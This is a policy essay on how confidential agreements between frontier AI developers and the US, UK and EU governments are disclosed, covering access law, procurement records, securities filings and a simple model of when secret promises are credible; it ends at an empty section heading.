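# Disclosure of Confidential Agreements Between AI Developers and Governments

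## The agreements and what is kept confidential about them

Frontier AI developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models, have signed a growing number of agreements with governments. Some cover military use of the models. Others let government scientists test a model before its public release, or give officials early access so they can prepare for what it can do. Some are paid contracts, and others are memoranda of understanding, which usually create no legally enforceable duty. In the United States, the public tends to learn of these agreements from press releases, while the parties keep the text to themselves. A confidential agreement is any arrangement between a developer and a government, binding or not, whose existence, terms or results the parties withhold from the public.

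Developers and governments both have ordinary reasons to keep their agreements confidential. Developers want to protect their trade secrets and prevent the theft of unreleased models. Governments do not want hostile states to know how they test models for dangerous skills or how their armed forces use them. But these agreements also contain promises that people rely on when they ask whether anyone is keeping powerful AI in check, such as a promise that outsiders will test a model before release or that an army will not use it for certain purposes. It is hard to hold either party to a promise that no one else has read. The question is therefore whether making such agreements public, by law or by leak, changes what the parties do and gives everyone else better grounds for believing them.

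### Kinds of agreement

In July 2025 the US Department of Defense signed prototype agreements with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, each worth up to $200 million. The companies agreed to build trial versions of AI tools for the armed forces, for uses ranging from logistics and intelligence to combat. Much of what the public knows about the terms comes from The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal*. The article draws on more than 400 pages that the outlet obtained by suing under the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), which lets anyone request federal records, subject to nine exemptions. The government blacked out large parts of many of these pages. They include later amendments to the agreements, and Anthropic and the department fell out in early 2026 while negotiating amendments of this kind.

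In August 2024 the US AI Safety Institute, part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), announced separate memorandums on model testing with OpenAI and Anthropic. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, each memorandum sets up a framework for the institute to receive major new models before and after their public release. The institute also planned to work with its British counterpart to give the companies feedback on possible safety improvements.

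The institute has changed its name twice since then. In June 2025 it became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), its name during most of the events relevant here. By November 2026 its web page, NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, used a third name. The likely reason is a presidential order of 29 September. Under that order, according to NIST's *Super intelligence*, the agency is adding the term "super intelligence" to its communications.

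On 5 May 2026 CAISI announced further agreements, with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* gives more detail than the 2024 announcement. By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models. Developers frequently provide versions of their models with safeguards reduced or removed, so that testers can measure what the models can do without them. Evaluators from across government may take part, and the agreements support testing in classified environments.

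The same announcement mentions that the government had renegotiated the earlier partnerships to fit the commerce secretary's directives and the administration's AI Action Plan. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* reports that a spokesperson confirmed this for OpenAI and Anthropic, whose partnerships now "reflect updated MOUs". The 2024 terms have therefore changed, and NIST's announcements contain the text of neither version. They also leave out most of what a reader would want to know to judge the agreements, including how many days before release CAISI gets a model and whether it may publish what it finds. The 2024 announcement refers to feedback and the 2026 one to "voluntary product improvements", which suggests that a developer can ignore a bad result, but the actual clause could be stricter or looser.

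Early-access arrangements are the newest kind of agreement. An executive order of 2 June 2026, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, directed several agencies to design a voluntary framework with developers. Under the framework, a developer can ask the government whether a model in development counts as a "covered frontier model", based on its ability to carry out cyber operations. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days, subject to confidentiality and nondisclosure requirements, and can work with officials to choose the "trusted partners" who get the model early. This access period comes before the developer plans to release the model to other trusted partners, and public release may come later still. The Next Web's *The White House says its AI framework is done* (2026) describes the period more broadly,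 as a 30-day review before release. The order also says that its section on the framework must not be read as authorising a mandatory licence.

The White House finished the framework in August but had not released it by 10 September, when CBS News published *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

Public pledges are the least confidential of these agreements. On 29 September 2026, six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, and the president published it the same day (Hiscott and Hendrycks, *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*, 2026). The accord is voluntary and one page long (Crowell & Moring, *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord*, 2026).

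The British government, by contrast, has published the text of some of its memoranda with developers on its website, including one with Anthropic (February 2025) and one with OpenAI (July 2025). A government can therefore publish this sort of document and still find developers willing to sign. Publishing the American testing agreements might do more harm, because a testing agreement may contain operational detail, while the British memoranda are broad statements of cooperation. Britain has testing agreements too. Fox Business' *Trump admin to review AI models from Google, Microsoft, xAI* reports that in May 2026 Microsoft announced one with the UK's AI Security Institute, similar to its agreement with CAISI. Microsoft's two agreements would make a better comparison than the published memoranda, because they involve the same company and the same purpose under two governments.

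### What can be secret

The parties to an agreement can keep at least four things about it from the public, and in practice some of these become public without the others.

The existence of an agreement can itself be kept confidential. People cannot request, debate or report on an agreement they don't know exists. Among the American cases, the early-access framework comes closest to this. The public knows that the framework exists, but the White House would not tell The Next Web's reporters who had seen it or when companies would start using it, so it is unclear whether any particular developer has an arrangement under it.

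The terms of an agreement are the words the parties agreed on. A reader who has only a summary of them has to trust whoever wrote it.

How the parties interpret an agreement can also be confidential, and this is easier to overlook. The 2024 memoranda promise access to "major" new models. If a developer retrains an existing model and releases it under a slightly higher version number, the developer might consider this a minor update and CAISI might not. They could settle the matter by email or in a side agreement, which is a separate document or understanding that changes what the main text means in practice. Publishing the memorandum would not reveal any of this. The June order is a real example. Anyone can read it, but outsiders can't work out which models it covers because the director of the National Security Agency decides that with a classified benchmarking process.

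The last is performance, meaning what the parties did under the agreement and what they found. CAISI was once fairly open about this. A June 2026 copy of NIST's list of CAISI news has entries for two joint pre-deployment tests with the British institute, so for a time the public could read results from an agreement whose text it had never seen. Later in 2026, it became doubtful that CAISI would keep publishing results. The Wall Street Journal, citing unnamed sources, reported that administration officials had told CAISI to pause its public reports on model reviews while the June order took effect; Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* relays the story. On 26 June, Senator Ted Budd wrote to the National Cyber Director and the White House's director of science and technology policy about these reports (Office of Senator Budd, *CAISI Letter*, 2026).

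Any pause was partial, temporary or late. By November the center's page listed an assessment of GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai had released on 16 June. But GLM-5.2 is an open-weight model, which anyone can download and test without the developer's consent. The listing is therefore weak evidence about whether CAISI will publish the findings that the agreements produce, which concern unreleased American models.

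The table sorts the instances by these four objects. "Unknown" means unknown to the public.

| Agreement | Existence | Terms | Interpretation | What was done or found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pentagon prototype agreements, July 2025 | Public | Partly public, heavy redactions | Mostly unknown | Mostly unknown |
| CAISI with OpenAI and Anthropic, 2024, since renegotiated | Public | Summary of the 2024 version; changes unknown | Unknown | Some early test results public; the rest unknown |
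| CAISI with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, May 2026 | Public, but the official page is gone | Summary only | Unknown | Unknown, apart from a count of all CAISI evaluations |
| Early access under the June 2026 order | Framework public; individual arrangements unknown | Order public; framework not | Threshold classified | Unknown |
| White House Accord, September 2026 | Public | Public | Some target dates public | Unknown |
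| UK memoranda with Anthropic and OpenAI, 2025 | Public | Public | Unknown | Unknown from the text alone |

The interpretation column contains the least information, and publishing the main text would add little to it. The Accord is the one partial exception. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that, after a meeting on 3 December 2026, the White House announced dates by which the signatories should have auditors and internal controls in place. The parties made this working understanding public voluntarily.

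### The announcement that disappeared

The Commerce Department announced the three agreements in the May 2026 row on Tuesday 5 May. Rozen (2026) reports in *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website* that on the following Monday the link to the announcement led to a "page not found" message, and later redirected to CAISI's own site. Spokespeople for the department and the White House did not immediately answer Reuters' questions, and Rozen found no clear reason for the deletion.

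The Next Web's *The White House is at war with itself* places the removal amid a fight between the Commerce Department, the intelligence agencies and pro-industry factions over who should control AI policy. This is plausible background, but it does not establish who took the page down or why. A more ordinary explanation, such as an official who had not cleared the wording, would fit the known facts about as well.

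The page probably did not come back. The June copy of the CAISI news list has no entry for the announcement, although it still has what appears to be the entry for the 2024 one. A copy of NIST's wider list of AI news from 15 November 2026 has no entry either, although it includes CAISI's April evaluation of a Chinese model. This is an inference, because a page can remain at its old address without appearing in any list, but its absence from two lists copied more than five months apart supports it.

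The deletion kept little secret. News outlets had already reported the agreements, a copy of the page from 5 May survives, and NIST had emailed the opening paragraphs to its subscribers. The deletion is also no sign that the agreements lapsed, since in November the center's mandate still included making voluntary agreements with developers. It did, however, leave the public without a current government statement that the agreements existed and roughly what they involved. People could still cite copies of the page, but the government had withdrawn it without saying whether any of it was wrong. The party that makes a voluntary announcement can withdraw it at any time, which is one reason to distinguish announcements from more durable ways an agreement can become public.

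### Forms of disclosure

*Registration* means depositing an agreement, or a record of it, with a designated body, whether or not the public can read it. States register treaties with the United Nations, for example. A register open only to a legislative committee would reveal the agreements' existence to that committee but not to anyone else.

*Publication* means making the text available to anyone, as Britain did with its memoranda. Readers need the executed text, the version the parties signed, because a draft may contain clauses that one side later refused.

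In *partial disclosure*, one party publishes selected passages of an agreement. The passages may be genuine, but the party that chose them has an interest in the impression they make, and the omitted definitions or exceptions could change their meaning. The CAISI announcements disclose less than this, because they describe the agreements without quoting any clause.

*Compelled release* is disclosure that a statute, a court or a parliament forces on a party. The Intercept's documents were released this way, and they show two of its limits. The government decided what to black out, at least initially, and two of the documents were drafts that the Defense Department released by mistake, according to both the department and OpenAI.

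A *leak* is disclosure by someone without authority to disclose. The mistaken drafts were not leaked, because the department itself released them. The difference matters to a reader trying to establish what a document is. After a compelled release, the reader can ask an identifiable office where a page came from and whether anyone signed it, but after a leak there may be nobody who can or will answer.

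### Whose behaviour, and credibility to whom

"Behaviour" covers what the two parties do under an agreement, including whether the developer hands over its models on time, whether the government keeps to the limits on use, and what either does after a worrying test result. It also covers how they write the next agreement once they know or fear that others will read it. Companies and governments outside the agreement can also change their behaviour, and some arguments for disclosure depend on this.

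A stated commitment is credible to the extent that an outsider has reason to believe that it exists and that the parties will keep it. These two beliefs need separate evidence. The signed text is strong evidence that the commitment exists, but much weaker evidence that the parties will keep it. Outsiders would also want to see that the parties have kept it so far, or that breaking it carries a penalty they would rather avoid.

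How much either kind of evidence helps depends on who receives it. The other party to an agreement has already read the terms, but disclosure can still affect that party by making a breach more embarrassing for whichever side commits it. The other party may also know little about how the agreement is carried out. According to The Intercept, when Bloomberg News asked Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, whether the US military had used his company's tools in a particular airstrike, he replied that he did not know.

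Rival developers have a more commercial interest. A company considering a costly restriction will want to know whether its competitors have accepted the same one, because if they haven't, it may lose the contract to them. Rumour and press statements are a poor basis for deciding whether to accept the restriction.

Other countries want to know what the United States checks AI models for, and whether the models used in their own hospitals and banks have undergone any of those checks. Keeping the early-access framework private leaves allied governments guessing, along with researchers, policymakers and companies outside the process, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026).

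The public, including its legislators, starts with the least information about the agreements and has the weakest means of getting more. Developers and governments write their announcements for this same audience.

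## What the law already makes public

An outsider who wants more than an announcement has to rely on disclosure law. Two hypothetical agreements illustrate how much that law makes available. In the testing agreement, a developer promises to give government testers each major new model 30 days before release, and the testers promise not to publish their findings without the developer's consent. Neither side pays the other. Months later, an official and a company lawyer agree by email that a retrained version of an old model doesn't count as major. The military agreement is for a prototype and is worth up to $200 million. It has a clause ruling out certain uses, a technical annex written by the developer's engineers, and an amendment that went through several drafts. Suppose the United States and Britain each have a version of both agreements, the European Union has the closest equivalents,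 and someone with no inside contacts asks to read them.

### Asking an American agency

A FOIA request to a federal agency has to describe the record well enough for staff to find it. The agency has 20 working days to decide, or 30 in unusual circumstances. A requester who is refused can appeal within the agency, which has another 20 working days to decide the appeal. If the appeal fails, the requester can sue in a federal district court. If the agency misses its deadline, the requester can sue without appealing first. The judge reviews the request afresh, and the agency has to justify what it withheld. The court can order release and make the government pay the requester's legal fees.

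Nobody is fined simply for answering late, however, so the deadline mostly determines when a requester may sue. Agencies often miss it. They persistently struggle to answer in time and have built up large backlogs, according to *Federal Information Transparency* (Arkin, 2026), testimony to a Senate committee on behalf of the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress.

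The early-access framework is the subject of one such lawsuit. On 7 August 2026, the nonprofit Protect Democracy asked four agencies for the framework's text, participants, legal basis and terms of participation (Protect Democracy, *Office of the National Cyber Director Complaint*, 2026). It also asked them to release any part they could separate from exempt material (Protect Democracy, *Combined FOIA Requests*, 2026). It sued on 1 September, a few days before the ordinary deadline of 20 working days. The likely reason is that each request sought expedited processing, as Protect Democracy (2026) notes in a declaration from the same case. An agency has ten days to decide whether to expedite a request, and the requester can sue if it refuses or doesn't respond.

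FOIA applies only to agencies. It doesn't cover the developer's own copy of the testing agreement or the files of White House staff whose only job is to advise the president. It also works almost entirely on request. An agency must post a released record online once people have asked for it three times, but someone has to make the first request and know roughly what to ask for.

### Classified, confidential and internal

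Once staff have found the record, they check it for exempt passages. Exemption 1 covers information that an official has properly classified in the interest of national defence or foreign policy. NIST's agreements aren't classified merely because they support classified testing. An agency could black out a list of the weapons-related skills it tests for and still release the 30-day clause. In the military agreement, the clause on forbidden uses might be classified if it revealed something about operations. A requester can challenge the withholding in court, although judges usually defer to officials on what would damage national security.

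Exemption 4 matters more for agreements with companies. It covers trade secrets, as well as commercial or financial information that comes from outside the government and is "privileged or confidential". According to *Exemption 4 after the Supreme Court's Ruling*, the Justice Department's guidance for federal agencies, courts spent decades working out what "confidential" meant. Under the leading test from 1974, information was confidential if releasing it would make it harder for the government to get such information in future or would substantially harm the supplier's competitive position. In 1992 the federal appeals court in Washington made an exception to this test, allowing agencies to withhold information that a company had given voluntarily and did not customarily make public.

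In *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019), the Supreme Court rejected the competitive-harm test. A newspaper had asked the Agriculture Department how much each store received in food-stamp payments. The trial judge found the feared harm to retailers speculative and ordered release, and a grocers' trade group appealed when the department would not. The trade group won 6–3, according to SCOTUSblog. Information now counts as confidential at least where its owner keeps it private and gave it to the government under an assurance of privacy. The Court did not decide whether the assurance is necessary.

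The Justice Department tells agencies to look for evidence of how the company or its industry actually treats the information, and to consider whether the government gave an explicit or implied assurance of confidentiality. *How private companies reaping taxpayer largesse use trade secrets* (Spivack, 2026) therefore overstates the ruling when it argues that a company now need only label information "confidential" to force the government to keep it secret. But the paper is right that the ruling made it easier to keep information secret, since a requester can no longer win just by showing that the feared harm is speculative.

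The ruling probably changed less for the testing agreement than for the military one. The 1992 exception already covered a developer that handed over a model under a voluntary memorandum, at least in the Washington courts, where many FOIA cases end up. Courts generally treated what a company had to submit to win a government contract as a required submission, so the harm test used to apply to the military agreement.

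Exemption 4 also covers only information that comes from outside the government, which helps the requester. According to the Justice Department's guidance, the price the government pays a supplier reflects the government's own actions, which will often undercut a company's claim that it expected secrecy. One could argue the same about the promise not to publish test findings, because the government made that promise. The 30-day clause is harder to classify, since both sides wrote it and it reveals something about the developer's release schedule.

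Requesters can also rely on a 2016 amendment, which lets an agency withhold a record only if it reasonably foresees harm to an interest that the exemption protects, or if another law forbids release. It was unclear how this fit with *Argus Leader*, which removed the need to show competitive harm. In a dispute over records about border wall prototypes, a federal judge called the issues novel and declined to rule for either side on Exemptions 4 and 5 (the opinion is on Justia). Requesters have since used the amendment to demand that agencies explain the harm in concrete terms.

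The incentives still favour withholding. The agency normally tells the company about the request and invites objections, and the company can sue to stop the release. An official who discloses a trade secret without legal authority commits a crime, whereas blacking out too much exposes the agency to a lawsuit if the requester can afford one.

Exemption 5 protects internal government documents, including drafts and advice that precede a decision. For deliberations, the protection lasts up to 25 years. The Pentagon could use it for a memo in which its lawyers discuss how much to concede on the use clause. The signed agreement is not a draft, so the protection for drafts doesn't cover it. The exemption also fits poorly with drafts sent to the developer. In 2001 the Supreme Court refused to treat letters from Native American tribes to the Interior Department as internal, because the tribes were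 pressing their own interests in a dispute over water. A company negotiating a contract is doing much the same. The email about what counts as a "major" model is a poor fit for the same reason, although the developer could still invoke Exemption 4.

### Prototype agreements

The military agreement would probably be an other transaction agreement, a US government contract form for prototypes that is exempt from most procurement rules. GAO's *Other Transaction Agreements* (2025) explains that contracting officials tailor the terms instead of using standard ones. Outsiders can look up many of the standard clauses in an ordinary federal contract without seeing the document, but they can learn little about an other transaction agreement this way.

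Section 4021 of Title 10 of the U.S. Code also protects some records related to these agreements from FOIA. For five years after the Defense Department receives a company's proposal and supporting documents, no one can use FOIA to compel their release. The same applies to business plans and technical information that the company submitted in confidence. The company must have submitted all of this material in a process that could lead to an award. The protection doesn't cover the signed agreement itself. So if the technical annex began as part of the developer's proposal, the department could withhold the annex but would need another reason to withhold the use clause. For an award in mid-2025, the protection would last until about mid-2030, and Exemption 4 might apply after that.

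Section 4022 requires the department to give the defence committees 30 days' notice before it uses this authority for a prototype that it expects to cost more than $500 million. Between $100 million and $500 million, a written finding by a senior official is enough, so the $200 million agreement needs no advance notice. The department must also notify the committees of a follow-on production deal worth more than $100 million. Agreements with payments above $5 million must let the head of GAO examine the parties' records, subject to some exceptions, but this doesn't give the public access to them.

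The Intercept has obtained documents from agreements of this kind through FOIA, though it had to sue for them. A separate law might also protect testing agreements from disclosure. CAISI has signed a cooperative research and development agreement with a nonprofit, according to NIST's *CAISI signs CRADA with OpenMined to Enable Secure AI Evaluations*. The law on such agreements forbids agencies to disclose the partner's confidential commercial information and lets them withhold some research results for up to five years. If any testing agreement since the 2024 memoranda uses this form, its findings could be harder to obtain than its terms.

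### What the spending records show

Some details of government spending are public without anyone having to request them. A 2021 law requires the Defense Department to collect the participants, dates and amounts of its other transaction agreements in a public database, unless the secretary considers an entry inappropriate on national security grounds. The law doesn't require the database to include the text of the agreements.

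OpenAI's prototype agreement has a public entry on HigherGov, a commercial site that copies federal procurement records. The entry lists the company, a two-sentence purpose, a start date of 16 June 2025 and an end date that has moved from June 2026 to June 2027. It doesn't mention permitted uses, safeguards or who decides disputes. Some of its basic facts also differ from other accounts. The Pentagon announced the agreement as worth up to $200 million, with just under $2 million committed at the start (Breaking Defense, 2025), but the entry gives the potential value as $1,999,999. The entry puts the work in Las Vegas, while the announcement puts most of it around Washington. The June start date is a month earlier than the July date The Intercept gives for all four companies' agreements.

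A search of USAspending.gov, the government's official public source of spending data, can miss these entries. Arkin identified $77.5 billion in Defense Department other transaction agreements from fiscal years 2021 to 2025 that appeared in SAM.gov, the contracting database, but not in USAspending.gov. The law behind USAspending.gov neither lists nor excludes these agreements. The White House budget office advised agencies to report them according to the type of funding they most resemble, while the Treasury thought agencies should not report them. GAO has suggested that Congress require agencies to report them.

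A public entry can also go unread. The HigherGov record of OpenAI's $3.5 million agreement with US Cyber Command describes it only as "AI PLATFORM TRAINING". Poulson's *OpenAI contract with U.S. Cyber Command went unnoticed* says that almost nobody discussed the agreement, even though it committed more money than the prototype agreement that made headlines. It adds that viewing the entry on SAM.gov now requires a login, and that a security researcher inserted two fake $1 subawards to OpenAI into official databases. This is one journalist's newsletter, but GAO has found errors in subaward data too, including a subaward of $1 quintillion. Military entries also arrive late, with a 90-day reporting lag according to GovWin IQ's *An Update on Defense Other Transaction Authority and Commercial Solutions Opening Use*.

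The testing agreement involves no payment, so it leaves no entry in any of these databases.

### Britain

The UK's Freedom of Information Act 2000 also gives authorities 20 working days to respond, with more time if they need to weigh the public interest. A requester would ask the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology for the testing agreement, because the AI Security Institute is part of that department. After an internal review, the requester can complain for free to the Information Commissioner, an independent regulator. The commissioner can order release, either side can appeal to a tribunal, and a court can treat defiance of the order as contempt. A minister can override the commissioner, but this rarely happens. This route is much more practical than an American lawsuit for someone without a lawyer.

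Most of the relevant exemptions require the authority to weigh the harm of release against the public interest, including those for defence, commercial interests, policy still in development and national security in general. Information that comes from or relates to the intelligence agencies is exempt without this weighing. If the signals-intelligence agency GCHQ helps with the testing, for example, the passages about its role are exempt however much the public would gain from reading them.

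Another exemption covers information that someone supplied in confidence, and it looks similar to the American Exemption 4. In 2006 a tribunal held that an agreement between Derry City Council, which owned an airport, and the airline Ryanair was not information that either party had obtained from the other, because they had made it together. On that reasoning, the developer can't use the confidence exemption for the 30-day clause merely because the agreement contains a nondisclosure term. The exemption might still protect technical information that the developer supplied, and the authority could argue that release would damage commercial interests.

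The Procurement Act 2023 requires authorities to publish information about the contracts it covers without waiting for a request. An authority must publish a notice of the main details within 30 days of signing and, if the contract's estimated value is above £5 million, generally a copy of the contract within 90 days. The deadlines are longer for some contracts, mainly those for social and similar services. The military agreement is well above the £5 million threshold, but an authority may redact information for national security, or because it is commercially sensitive and there is an overriding public interest in withholding it. The Act also exempts some contracts, including those for certain research services and those where national security requires an exemption, so a ministry might not have to publish a prototype agreement at all. A supplier harmed by a breach can sue under the Act,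 but members of the public cannot. The Act does not cover the testing agreement because nobody is buying anything.

### The European Union

Regulation 1049/2001 gives EU citizens and residents a right to documents held by the Parliament, the Council and the Commission. The Commission has 15 working days to answer a request and can extend this by another 15. The same limits apply if the applicant asks it to reconsider. After that, the applicant can go to the EU's General Court or complain to the European Ombudsman, whose recommendations are not binding. The Commission must refuse access if release would undermine defence or public security, even if there is a strong public interest in disclosure. It must also refuse if release would undermine commercial interests, unless there is an overriding public interest in disclosure.

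The military agreement has no close counterpart at EU level, because member states run their own armed forces. A national defence ministry would sign such an agreement, and national access law would apply to it, although the regulation would cover any copy that reached the Commission.

A testing agreement with the Commission's AI Office is easier to imagine, but the AI Act gives the Commission its own power to evaluate general-purpose models, so it may not need one. With or without an agreement, Article 78 of the Act obliges the Commission and national authorities to protect confidential information they obtain while applying the Act, including trade secrets and source code. The article gives outsiders no right of access. They can still request documents under the access regulation, but it is unclear how easily the Commission could use Article 78 to refuse. EU courts have let the Commission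 presume that whole files are confidential in merger and state-aid cases. If they extended that presumption to model evaluations, an applicant would have to rebut it before arguing for the release of any particular clause.

The Covid vaccine contracts best show what happens without such a presumption. The Commission bought vaccines for the member states in 2020 and 2021. When members of the European Parliament and private individuals asked for the contracts, it released them with heavy redactions. In July 2024 the General Court ruled that the Commission had not justified all of these. It had not shown how fuller access to the clauses on compensating manufacturers for damages claims would harm their commercial interests, and it had wrongly withheld the names of officials who had declared that they had no conflict of interest. The court let other redactions stand, and the Commission appealed.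 An AI agreement could easily contain a similar clause on who pays if a model causes damage, and the ruling suggests that calling the clause "commercially sensitive" is not enough to justify withholding it. However, the applicants waited about three years for the ruling, and the emergency had ended by then.

A second case concerned the parties' communications outside the contract. A *New York Times* journalist asked the Commission for text messages between its president, Ursula von der Leyen, and Pfizer's chief executive, Albert Bourla. The Commission replied that it held none. The General Court annulled that reply in May 2025. The newspaper had produced credible evidence that the messages had existed, so the Commission had to explain where it had looked and what had happened to them. The email about "major" models is the same sort of record. The ruling makes it harder for an institution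 to simply deny that it holds such records, but it doesn't make deleted messages recoverable.

### Securities filings

The access laws above all bind public bodies, but securities law can require the developer itself to disclose. In the United States, a listed company that signs a material contract outside its ordinary course of business must report it within four business days and file the text no later than with its next periodic report. A company going public files its material contracts with its registration statement. Companies generally do not have to file an ordinary commercial contract unless their business substantially depends on it. If a company leaves out something material, the Securities and Exchange Commission can take action and investors can sue.

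For Alphabet, which owns Google and takes in hundreds of billions of dollars a year, a $200 million ceiling is far too small to matter on financial grounds alone. Selling AI is also its ordinary business. OpenAI and Anthropic are smaller, but $2 million of committed money is trivial for them too. The testing agreement has no price, but it might matter more to investors if it let the government delay a flagship model. The company might then describe the agreement in a paragraph about risks without having to file its text.

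When a company files a contract, it may redact terms that are not material and that it treats as private. The Securities and Exchange Commission used to require that disclosing the terms would also be likely to cause competitive harm, but it dropped that condition after the *Argus Leader* decision. Companies do not have to file classified information.

No AI developer's filing appears to have disclosed the text of one of these government agreements, but the evidence is thin. The Intercept relied on a FOIA lawsuit and Poulson on procurement records, and neither cites a securities filing. New filings could soon include such text. Protect Democracy noted in September 2026 that two leading AI companies were reportedly preparing very large public offerings. A company can have its draft registration statement reviewed in private, but must file it publicly at least 15 days before it starts marketing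 the shares to investors.

### The parts that no rule covers

No rule in any of the three jurisdictions requires anyone to announce that the testing agreement exists. It creates no spending record, it is not a procurement contract, and it is probably not material to investors. Laws that make governments register or report their agreements with other states don't cover an agreement with a company. An outsider who learns of the agreement can request the text, with a fair chance of getting the 30-day clause in Britain and a smaller chance in the United States. An outsider could in principle also request the email about "major" models, but few people would know to ask for it. If the two sides had settled the point by phone and nobody had taken notes, there would be no record to request. No access law covers what the developer did inside the company after a bad test result.

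The military agreement is easier to detect. Its existence, parties and approximate price will usually become public, although a national security exception can keep even those secret. None of the disclosure rules guarantees the release of the use clause, and each contains at least one exception that an official could plausibly apply to it. US law separately protects the annex from disclosure for five years. Records of how the armed forces used the system, and whether they stayed within the clause, will mostly be classified or won't exist.

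Another gap is timing. If someone requested the testing agreement on the day the developer handed over a model and the agency met its deadline exactly, the answer would arrive about four weeks later, just before the model's release.

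## Whether a confidential promise can be believed

Outsiders who request a confidential agreement and don't get it, or get it too late, still have to decide how far to trust a promise that only the parties have read. Advocates of disclosure tend to say they should not trust it very far, because a party that breaks a secret promise faces weaker consequences. This argument can be put in a simple mathematical form, which also helps identify cases where publishing an agreement would make no difference.

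### When keeping a promise pays

Suppose a developer has promised to give government testers a new model 30 days before release. A rival is about to launch, so the developer would gain something by skipping the test. Call that gain *g*. Let *p* be the chance that someone able to punish the developer finds out, and let *L* be the loss that follows, such as cancelled contracts, departing customers or a fine. A developer that weighs only these things keeps its promise when

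*pL* > *g*

or in words, when the expected penalty is greater than the gain.

For example, a developer might gain 10 units (*g*) by breaking its promise. While the agreement is secret, only the government can punish a breach. If it catches a breach half the time (*p* = 0.5) and imposes a penalty of 15 (*L*), the expected penalty is 7.5. This is less than the gain, so the developer breaks the promise. After publication, journalists, researchers and rivals can also look for a breach, and customers and legislators can add penalties. If this raises *p* to 0.7 and *L* to 25, the expected penalty is 17.5, which exceeds the gain, so the developer keeps the promise.

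Now suppose the government also gains from the breach. Officials might be willing to give up the test to get the model on the market before a Chinese competitor's. They ignore the breach, so only outsiders are left to punish it. Outsiders can see the release date but not what happened in the testing laboratory, so say *p* is 0.3. Even if *L* stays at 25, the expected penalty is only 7.5. Publication isn't enough here without an auditor who can look inside the laboratory and raise *p* above 0.4.

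| Situation | Who can punish | *p* | *L* | *pL* | Does the promise hold when *g* = 10? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secret agreement | Government | 0.5 | 15 | 7.5 | No |
| Published agreement | Government and outsiders | 0.7 | 25 | 17.5 | Yes |
| Published agreement, government gains from the breach | Outsiders only | 0.3 | 25 | 7.5 | No |

The numbers are illustrative. Nobody has measured any of these quantities for an AI agreement.

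The penalty of 25 in the bottom row is probably too high. If 15 of it would come from the government, a government that wants the breach won't impose that part, leaving only the 10 that outsiders can impose. An auditor then can't make the promise believable, because even if a breach were certain to be detected, the penalty would only equal the gain. Outsiders would also need a heavier penalty, such as one under a law that someone other than the national government can enforce.

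With these numbers, publication changes the developer's decision only if the gain from breaking the promise is between 7.5 and 17.5. If the gain is smaller, the developer keeps the promise even in secret, and if it is larger, the developer breaks the promise even if it is published. Secret promises can therefore still have value, but publication matters most for promises that are moderately tempting to break. A developer might keep a secret promise to give testers access to a model it has already finished, but break even a published promise to delay a flagship launch by two months.

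The condition leaves out some reasons a developer might keep a promise, such as that its staff believe in it or that breaking it would damage a relationship the developer needs for years (though the second can be counted as part of *L*). The condition also treats the wording of the promise as fixed, but parties who expect publication may agree to different wording.

### Audience costs

The idea that publicity makes a promise more damaging to break is best known from the study of international crises. In *Domestic Political Audiences and the Escalation of International Disputes* (1994), the political scientist James Fearon modelled two states in a public standoff. Each can attack, back down or escalate. A leader who escalates in public and then backs down incurs an "audience cost" at home, which grows as the crisis goes on. Leaders who don't intend to fight therefore have a reason not to escalate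 very far, so escalating further gives the other side some evidence that a leader will fight. A private threat doesn't carry an audience cost, so on this view it is less informative.

In a 1997 paper, Fearon distinguished two ways to make a signal costly. Leaders can *tie hands*, by accepting a penalty that applies only if they break the commitment, or *sink costs*, by spending up front whatever happens later. Publishing a testing agreement is a way to tie hands. Building a secure facility for government testers sinks costs, and it can reassure the government even if the public never hears about it.

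Researchers disagree about whether audiences punish leaders this way. In survey experiments by Michael Tomz (2007), people disapproved more of a president who made a threat and backed down than of one who stayed out of the crisis. Jack Snyder and Erica Borghard (2011) studied historical crises and found little evidence that the mechanism mattered much. Leaders usually avoided making threats too clear to back out of, and the public cared more about whether the policy was good than about whether the leader was consistent.

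Both problems seem worse for AI agreements. A company that expects to publish a promise can word it so loosely that it is hard to break. And voters see military crises on the evening news, but most have never heard of a testing memorandum. The audience that might punish a developer is much smaller and consists of its employees, its business customers, some researchers and a few legislators. This audience could still matter, because a frontier developer hires from a small pool of people who have other offers. But publishing an agreement does not necessarily raise *L* sharply right away.

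### Secret promises between the parties

Diplomats often make secret promises, and they presumably think these are worth making. Two lines of research explain why the recipient of a secret promise can find it credible.

Shuhei Kurizaki's *Efficient Secrecy* (2007) uses a model to show that, under some conditions, a private threat can work as well as a public one even though it creates smaller audience costs. A leader who gives in to a public threat would look weak at home, but can concede quietly to a private one. If a government finds a dangerous flaw in an unreleased AI model, the developer might similarly fix it more readily after a private warning than after a public one.

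Keren Yarhi-Milo's *Tying Hands Behind Closed Doors* (2013) concerns reassurance, which is closer to a promise. A leader who secretly assures an adversary of something unpopular at home shows that he is serious, because the adversary could embarrass him by revealing it. President Nixon's private assurances to Beijing about Taiwan in the early 1970s, for example, would have caused him serious trouble in Washington if the Chinese had published them.

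Applied to AI, this reply explains why the counterpart would believe a secret promise, but it doesn't help the public, who don't know that the promise exists. The counterpart knows the terms, can often see whether the other side is keeping them, and can retaliate. In Yarhi-Milo's account, the secret is valuable because an audience at home would dislike it. If a developer secretly assured one agency that it would relax a published restriction, the assurance would be credible to the agency because the public would dislike it, which is also why outsiders should worry about it.

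The two camps therefore disagree less than they seem to. The parties to an agreement can trust each other even if it is secret, but the secrecy gives nobody else a reason to trust either of them.

### The framework that companies had to remember

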